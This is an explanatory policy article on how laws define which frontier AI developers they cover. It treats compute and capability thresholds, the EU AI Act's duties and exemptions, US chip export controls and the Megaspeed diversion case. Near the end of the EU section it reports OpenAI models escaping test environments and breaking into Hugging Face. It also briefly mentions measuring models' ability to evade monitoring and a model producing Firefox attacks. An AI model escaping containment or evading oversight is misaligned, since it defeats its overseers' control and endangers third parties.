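Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

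A developer could also easily cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

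He therefore wants to track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to publish figures on the last of these. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of research that AI performs, the company's oversight of its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

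Kaplan designed these measures for companies that want to pace development together, and they would be awkward in a statute. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can check. Nobody knows a model's capability before training it. How much AI speeds up a company's research is mainly visible from inside, so a regulator would need staff or evaluators there. The number of training operations is simple and can be estimated in advance but, as Nesov's guess shows, is hard for outsiders to check. A law could combine compute and capability, using a low compute threshold to decide who must run capability tests and the results to decide who has the heavier duties. A company that trains a strong model with relatively little compute would then at least have to test it.

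### A classified test for hacking

The federal government has chosen to test capability directly, but only for cyber risks and only with the companies' consent. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may measure their models' cyber capabilities in a classified benchmarking process, and a model that qualifies becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary arrangement that then gives the government secure early access, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defences.

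NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI* reports that the government may preview a model for 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan. The administration had withdrawn a similar order in May after David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Under the final text, nothing in the order may be read as creating a mandatory licence. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, and NIST, which develops technical standards, had 30 days to set the criteria for coverage.

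This test would catch models that SB 53 misses. An efficient or distilled Claude model with strong hacking skills would qualify whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. The danger is real, as GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox showed, but that model's developer, Z.ai, is Chinese and has no evident reason to submit a model to a classified American test. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

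Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies, and that people expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way with the leading developers.

There is a good reason for the secrecy, though smaller laboratories dislike it. A published hacking benchmark would show attackers which skills the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to fail it. But although a small laboratory can count its own operations, it can't compare its model with a score it hasn't seen, so in practice the framework will probably reach only the companies that officials already talk to.

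### Regulating the research budget

Some lawyers and legislators would base coverage on the company instead of its individual models. Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They proposed regulating a company as a whole once its spending on AI research and development passes a high figure, such as $1 billion a year. Banking and insurance regulators similarly supervise firms as well as their products.

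They argue in part that many of the risks aren't tied to any one model. A company may use an unreleased system to automate its own research, or fail to protect its algorithms from spies. Spending also tends to show which companies are at the frontier when the computing power used in a single training run no longer does.

The proposal gives quite different results in the earlier example. It would cover all of Anthropic's models, however much computing power they took to train, and the rival with $20 billion in revenue, provided that rival spent heavily on AI research. The independent laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would also join the top tier once its annual spending was high enough. A start-up that passed 10^26 operations on a modest budget would drop out.

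Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, with support from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. Its requirements, which include model documentation, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, increase with the developer's size. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill would apply only to "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models.

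The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn keeps a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's objection in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Few start-ups can train at that scale now, but as processors get cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies and ordinary models. Better algorithms also let strong models stay below it. A size test like California's would spare start-ups most of the burden, and McCandlish described Anthropic's recommendation of 10^25 as one for large developers.

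The choice between these federal texts could decide whether the state definitions survive. Obernolte's bill aims to replace differing state rules with uniform standards. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, though The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that the company thought the draft's wording on this point imprecise and would rewrite it. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

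Companies have some freedom to book computing power or salaries outside "research and development", which could keep them under a spending threshold. A firm that spends billions on advertising algorithms could cross the threshold without training anything like a frontier model, unless the law also covers what the money is spent on. Regulators would also struggle to verify the budget of a private Chinese company.

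The most serious objection is that a company that distils a rival's model or builds on published weights can reach a dangerous capability on a budget far below $1 billion, and a law based on spending would not cover it. New York's original act, with its $5 million figure and its clause on distilled models, would have come closer to covering such companies. How much this matters depends on the disagreement over weakest-link harms. If the main worry is what the richest laboratories do with unreleased systems, a spending test covers the right companies and very few others. But neither a spending test nor California's threshold does much about a criminal with a cheap model.

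## The EU AI Act, with its threshold, designation power and exemptions

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also starts from a count of operations, with a threshold of 10^25, a tenth of California's. Officials can release a model above the threshold from the heavier duties or impose those duties on a model below it. The Act does not use a revenue test to decide whom it covers.

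The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which developers the Commission believes the Act covers. The Commission bases its enforcement on this reading, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act calls the developers it covers "providers", and the Commission's AI Office supervises them.

### Two counts of operations

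The first step is to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Legally this depends on whether it can competently do a wide range of tasks. That is hard to check, so the Commission uses a simpler test as an indication. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with one billion parameters. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech passes the test but isn't general-purpose, while a model trained with less than 10^23 operations can still be general-purpose if it turns out to be versatile.

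Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with European copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

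For an ordinary language model, the Commission suggests estimating the operations as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 36 trillion tokens takes 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, tells Chinese developers that any frontier model with at least 70 billion parameters carries the full systemic-risk duties, but the guidelines contain no such test.

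The total includes the operations used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes the operations that trained the "parent" model in distillation. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on answers from a much larger one. If generating the answers took 2 × 10^24, the total is 8 × 10^24, and the small model stays below the threshold even if the larger one took 10^26 to train. If generating them took 5 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption applies.

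### Arguing with the threshold

A provider must estimate its total training compute before the main pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its total and notify the Commission if that expectation changes.

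With the notification, the provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts if training isn't finished, to show that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as evidence that a model poses no systemic risk, because it treats them as a way of managing that risk. It can later reverse an exemption if the facts change.

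The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that only matched the original GPT-4 would have met this definition in 2023 but would have a good case for an exemption now. The EU in effect judges a model's danger by how far it trails the best models, so it could exempt a model like GLM 5.3, which produced working attacks on Firefox without leading the field.

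The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include benchmark results, the number of parameters and the model's reach, which counts as high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A designated provider must comply from the moment it learns of the decision, and can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks to it through a delegated act, which is a secondary rule, whereas changing California's threshold requires a new law.

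Neither power appears to have been used by early December 2026. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in April, and there are no news reports of a designation. The scientific panel held only its second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

On the Commission's reading, a model enters the systemic-risk class as soon as it matches the most advanced models, even if its training compute is below the 10^25 threshold. But its provider has no duty to notify anyone, and as of July 2025 the Commission had not yet specified the benchmarks for identifying such models. In practice, their coverage depends on the AI Office noticing them.

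The EU's lower threshold already matters for the Claude models that Kaplan described. One trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would bring its developer the full set of duties in Europe but almost none under California's SB 53.

### Anyone who supplies the European market

The Act applies wherever the developer is based. An organisation becomes a provider when it first supplies a general-purpose model in the EU under its own name in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. It can supply the model through an online service, a cloud platform, a phone app or a download. When Moonshot posts a model's weights on a public site for Europeans to download, the provider is Moonshot, not the site's owner.

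A developer doesn't avoid the duties by selling its model through another company. 虎嗅网 reports that the German company Siemens is integrating Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. Alibaba is the provider of Qwen in this case, and Siemens has separate duties for the software. If Alibaba instead supplied Qwen to a Singaporean firm on terms that clearly ruled out use in the EU, and that firm sold a product containing it in Germany anyway, the firm would become the provider, despite knowing far less about the model than Alibaba.

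Unlike New York's definition of a "person", the Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities, so a state-run developer like the Swiss AI Initiative can qualify if it supplies a model commercially. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there, which gives the AI Office a local contact. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the office now expects them to have appointed one. Little public information is available about which Chinese developers have done so.

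Most of the large American developers have decided to show that they comply. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the European rules (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). DeepSeek took longer, releasing a summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December 2026 (每日经济新闻, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策*). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and an internal ethics committee oversees it.

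European rules probably influenced DeepSeek's framework, since "systemic risk" is the Act's term and the four categories closely match those in the EU's Code of Practice. However, DeepSeek presented the framework as internal, and the news report doesn't connect it to Europe. The Chinese signatories at Seoul had promised this kind of document and failed to produce it.

Chinese developers have reasons to be cautious about going further. According to 虎嗅网, a company that openly signs up to European rules to win customers there may draw the attention of Chinese authorities who want to restrict the export of frontier weights, while one that holds back faces higher compliance costs and has no say in how the rules develop.

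### Free licences and modified models

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from documenting them for the AI Office or for companies that build on them, and providers outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content, because publishing the weights doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The licence can't ban commercial use or require companies with very many users to get separate permission. The developer can't charge for access to the model, but may sell optional support or a premium version.

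The exemption ends when a model enters the systemic-risk class. Above 10^25 operations, an open-weight developer has the same duties as OpenAI unless it successfully argues for an exemption. The treatment of the leading open models from China and of Amazon's Ergo therefore depends, as it does for closed models, on how much compute they took and how close they are to the frontier.

Someone who modifies an open model can also take on duties. Under the Commission's indicative rule, they become a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead.

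| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Systemic risk, known to have taken 6 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^25 |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Ordinary, known to have taken 3 × 10^24 operations | 1 × 10^24 |
| Ordinary, compute unknown | about 3.3 × 10^22 |

Suppose a German firm downloads the model in the first row and spends 5 × 10^24 operations training it on legal texts. That is a twelfth of the original compute, so the firm doesn't become a provider. If the developer had kept its compute figure secret and the firm couldn't estimate it, the second row would apply. The developer's secrecy would then make the firm a provider of a model with systemic risk, and the firm would have to notify the Commission and manage those risks.

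The Commission expects few modifications to reach these levels at present. It reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effects of such a large change, which implies that the provider should plan for smaller ones. This matters for misuse because someone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model with far less than a third of its training compute, and so without becoming a provider. Under these rules, the AI Office can only ask the original developer whether it took that risk into account before publishing the weights.

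### Who signed the Code of Practice

A company that refuses to sign Europe's Code of Practice still has every duty in the Act, since the Code is only one way to prove compliance. Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, stayed outside the White House accord by not signing it. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk.

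Kroet (2025) reported 26 companies among the first to sign the code of practice. By September 2026, the list on the Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, had 21 full signatories but still included every company that Kroet named.

| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and twelve others |
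| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Nvidia, Tencent, Xiaomi, Z.ai |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI criticised the parts it didn't sign for "overreach", according to TechInformed. The company has to prove by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that don't sign miss out on the legal certainty that signatories gain.

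The Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code, and may reduce their fines to reflect the commitments they have kept. Non-signatories have to explain their own methods, for example by comparing them with the Code line by line, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta's refusal to sign has therefore probably given it more work and the AI Office more reason to look closely at it.

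Signing the Code is weak evidence of how careful a company is. Mistral signed the whole Code, though by METR's 2025 count it had not published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments. But the AI Office can now check whether Mistral follows the safety chapter, if any of its models is in the systemic-risk class.

Meta did sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, along with about 190 other organisations, according to 虎嗅网. No Chinese model developer signed that code either, though the computer maker Lenovo did.

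### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), whichever is higher under the guidelines. For the hypothetical rival with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

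Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has few people to read the answers. Stan found in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, but 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) lists no change to the duties on general-purpose models. The package delayed rules for high-risk systems, such as AI inside regulated products, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

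The first serious case arose from models getting out of their test environments. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face. 第一财经 reported that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to publicly raise a recall in connection with actual incidents.

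By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life begins with its main pretraining run and the provider is expected to manage systemic risks from then on, which suggests that the Act does cover models still in testing. The guidelines also list cyberattacks related to a model among the serious incidents that a provider must report.

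A developer that later sells the escaped model in Europe would struggle to argue that the earlier incident didn't count. The case for applying the Act is weaker if the model is only used inside the company. The guidelines treat internal use as supplying the market only if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used its strongest model only to speed up its own research could argue that it met neither condition.

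## Export controls on AI chips, which define who is shut out

A company that keeps its strongest model to itself may fall outside the European Act, but it still depends on suppliers for its processors. Since October 2022 the United States has used that dependence to hold back Chinese AI development. Its export controls require sellers of advanced AI chips to get a government licence before selling to certain buyers, and the government can refuse. Unlike a pledge or a safety law, which needs a list of developers to bind, an export control needs a list of developers to deny chips. The legal duty falls on the seller, so the developer's agreement isn't needed.

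The US government can therefore impose export controls without the consent of the developers they target. The controls can hinder a Chinese company that would never sign an American pledge, or a secret military laboratory, because both need chips. But they impose no safety duties, such as testing models or reporting incidents, and if a developer gets the chips another way, the controls have only raised the price.

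### Chips, countries and names

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, which have several layers. The first defines which chips are covered. The bureau multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and calls the result total processing performance. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of roughly 15,800. Since October 2023 the main limit has been 4,800, with lower limits for chips with high performance for their area. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, scores about 2,400.

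The 2022 version of the test also measured how fast chips exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower links but about the same arithmetic speed, and sold it in China until the bureau rewrote the test a year later.

The next layer sorts countries into groups, the most important of which is D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are delivered, so Alibaba's office in Singapore needs a licence just as its parent in Hangzhou does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, extends the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on. Companies with an American parent are exempt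 in those five countries if the seller files reports, so Microsoft could build a data centre in Johor without a licence but a Malaysian firm could not.

The third layer is the Entity List, which names organisations one at a time. The bureau added the Chinese AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek in October 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang, Zhipu (now Z.ai) in January 2025, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, in March 2025. According to Liang (2026), *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, American firms need a licence to supply a listed company with goods, software or technology, not just fast chips, and the government will probably refuse it.

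### Companies that a listed company owns

A listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name, and the list doesn't cover the subsidiary until the bureau finds and names it. In September 2025 the bureau tried to end this with a rule that extends a listing to any company in which listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. A firm that is 30% owned by one listed company and 25% by another would therefore count as listed.

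The rule was in force for about six weeks before Washington suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after it became an issue in trade talks with China. When the year ran out, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rule will come back into force unless the bureau acts again. On the day of the extension, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China put off its own export ban on 16 American organisations for another two months, citing the latest round of talks.

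The most recent listing of an AI company shows the effect of the suspension. On 23 November 2026 the bureau listed Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that it suspects of passing Nvidia chips to China. It also had to name Megaspeed's parent company, three Malaysian subsidiaries and a Thai one. The names Liang gives do not include an Indonesian subsidiary that Indonesian police had already raided. If Megaspeed owns at least half of that subsidiary, the ownership rule would have covered it automatically.

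The bureau also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, but not Alibaba itself. The ownership rule wouldn't change that even if it were in force, because it extends restrictions only from a listed owner to its subsidiaries.

Anthropic has applied a similar test to its own customers. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it doesn't serve, such as China. It argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever they operate. Unlike the government's rule, Anthropic's doesn't depend on a list, so it covers subsidiaries of every Chinese company. The government's cutoff is also slightly lower, so a joint venture exactly half owned by a listed Chinese company would fall under its rule but not Anthropic's.

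The table shows how these tests treat four buyers while the ownership rule is suspended.

| Buyer | Fast AI chips | Most other American products | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, in Beijing | Licence needed | Licence needed | Barred |
| A Japanese company wholly owned by Z.ai | Licence needed | Usually no licence | Barred |
| An unlisted Chinese developer, in Hangzhou | Licence needed | Usually no licence | Barred |
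| A Japanese company 40% owned by Z.ai | Usually no licence | Usually no licence | Allowed |

If the ownership rule returns, the second buyer will need a licence for the other products too. The fourth buyer will still be free to buy.

### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost any country, with exceptions that depended on the buyer's country.

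Eighteen close allies, among them Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy chips with few restrictions. China and the other embargoed countries could expect refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, fell into a middle tier, each with a limit of roughly 50,000 H100s or their equivalent through 2027. Trusted data centre companies could apply to exceed the limit, and a buyer could order up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

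The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Sending the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations to most of the world would have needed a licence. Closed models less powerful than the best open one were exempt, because anyone could already download something more powerful. Published weights were also exempt, because the officials behind the rule judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks at the time. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its model's weights, which would also make them available in China.

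Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, after complaints from the industry and middle-tier countries. The rule formally remained in place for another eighteen months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the earlier rule, including its category for model weights.

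If the weight control had survived, its 10^26 threshold would now miss many of the same strong models that California's law misses. But the problem that the country tiers addressed remains. The bureau has since imposed licence requirements on five countries because chips were leaking through places that the diffusion rule would have capped.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting time on processors in another country, sending its data there and bringing back the trained weights. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). No chips enter China in such a deal, and for years companies treated it as lawful.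 The November rule makes statements about the legal status of those earlier deals that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

The rule now requires a licence when a seller knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, which is low compared with the computing power used for a frontier training run. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations and about a year to perform 10^25.

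Data centres linked to work as one are counted together, which makes it harder to split a large training run between sites. A developer could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies. It would struggle to train a single large model on them, but it could use them to run experiments or serve customers.

Data centres that already rent out more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, which helps Chinese online shops and social media companies. That exemption could be hard to police, because the same processors can train both recommendation systems and language models.

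The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. That is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation, and it came while the Treasury secretary was publicly blaming the commerce secretary for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

### Megaspeed and the missing servers

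Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023 under Alice Huang, a Chinese executive. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), it received Nvidia's approval within four days and later became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. Liang cites an earlier Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. At roughly $40,000 per processor, including a share of the server cost, that would be over 100,000 processors, more than enough for a frontier training run.

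It isn't known how many of them reached China. Bloomberg found that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell in China, at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. The FBI asked Indonesian police to trace Nvidia chips at a Megaspeed subsidiary there, and the officers found racks with no processors in them (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*).

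Reuters reviewed internal records showing about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals for Nvidia hardware and computing power in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) says the total includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so Megaspeed can't have bought chips worth that much. Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary, appears often in the records, which show that it paid billions in refundable deposits and signed agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity until 2028.

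Those agreements show how hard it is for outsiders to tell the different gaps apart. The invoices for the servers could look identical whether Alibaba rented the machines in Malaysia or they went to Shanghai. The rental may have been lawful at the time, but moving them to Shanghai would have been smuggling.

American prosecutors describe a third arrangement, in which intermediaries lie about who is buying. In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two others (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The indictment alleges that they diverted at least $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, according to California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China*.

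On 8 December prosecutors added a Chinese national, Shuwei Shao, to the case and linked it to Megaspeed for the first time. They allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military, and arranged the servers' shipment to China (Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Prosecutors don't accuse Nvidia or its chief executive of taking part. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance.

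Nvidia's defence is that it didn't know its chips were being diverted. Jensen Huang answered questions from House members for 11 hours on 1 December. Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said Huang had accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had gone to China, which he had previously denied (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). At a hearing two days later, senators also asked him about his undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), whom American officials suspect of spying. Jensen Huang testified that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the level of Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer".

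An export control binds a seller according to what the seller knows, and each resale puts another company between Nvidia and the final user. But Nvidia had suspicions long before the government made a public decision. Commerce Department investigators asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. The listing came seventeen months later, and until then Nvidia's decision bound only Nvidia.

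The bureau can also privately notify a seller, through an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed. Scott has asked for a list of all such letters since January 2025, so Congress may learn which other customers the government has or hasn't privately shut out.

### What China can buy, and what Congress would change

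While officials were investigating smuggling, the government made it easier to sell to China openly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the administration loosened its policy in January 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, after lobbying by Huang. The bureau now considers licences for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The new rules cap the chips' total processing performance at 21,000 and also limit their memory speed. Exporters must also show that the sales won't leave American customers short, and can ship China no more than half the volume they sell in the United States.

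The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100, which the 2022 controls were meant to keep from China. Nvidia's Blackwell B200 scores around 36,000 and remains off limits to China. Meeks complained after the December interview that the administration had not carefully vetted and rejected H200 applications, which suggests the policy is still operating.

The Chip Security Act, one of several bills in Congress that would tighten different parts of the system, would require advanced chips to carry a way to check their location and require exporters to tell the bureau when chips turn up somewhere else. Of these bills, it bears most directly on Megaspeed, since a location check showing a chip in Shanghai instead of Indonesia would have raised the alarm without a police raid. It would do nothing about renting, because a rented chip stays where the exporter said it would be.

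The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. It targets the H200 policy and wouldn't affect smugglers, who don't apply for licences. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on selling chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it, so that Chinese factories can't get from Dutch or Japanese companies what American companies are barred from providing.

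### Whether shutting developers out works

Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese developers are short of computing power. The shortage forced Moonshot to turn away new subscribers in July 2026, and DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. The Megaspeed case also supports their view, since nobody would pay for shell companies, deposits and detours through three countries if the controls did not affect what a Chinese company can buy.

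The best Chinese model nevertheless trails the leader by only about three months. It is hard to tell from this gap whether the controls have failed, because we don't know how far behind Chinese companies would be without them, or if everyone obeyed them. Some of these companies may have trained on Nvidia's newest chips all along, in Malaysia or Shanghai. They can also distil stronger American models, which takes fewer chips. A chip shortage may limit how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than it limits the score of its best model. The controls would then still help against harms that grow with use, but much less against a single dangerous model.

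Huang has long argued that the controls backfire. In 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about half, with local rivals taking the rest. He has an interest in selling more chips, but the effect he describes is real. In January 2026, a year after the US added it to the Entity List, Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei processors. Chinese regulators have also discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for them.

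China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up that effort rather than started it. Huawei's output depends on foreign equipment and memory, which the United States also restricts, and on outside factories. In 2024 investigators found parts made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, in Huawei's AI processors. The November rule makes such orders harder to place for chip designers in countries subject to licensing.

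A government can only shut a developer out of chips that the developer can't make for itself. If Chinese companies stop needing American chips, Washington would lose its influence over them, and any future agreement that relies on tracking chip sales would have to include Chinese factories. Some treaty proposals would reserve chips for members, but this is an incentive only for countries that need to buy them.

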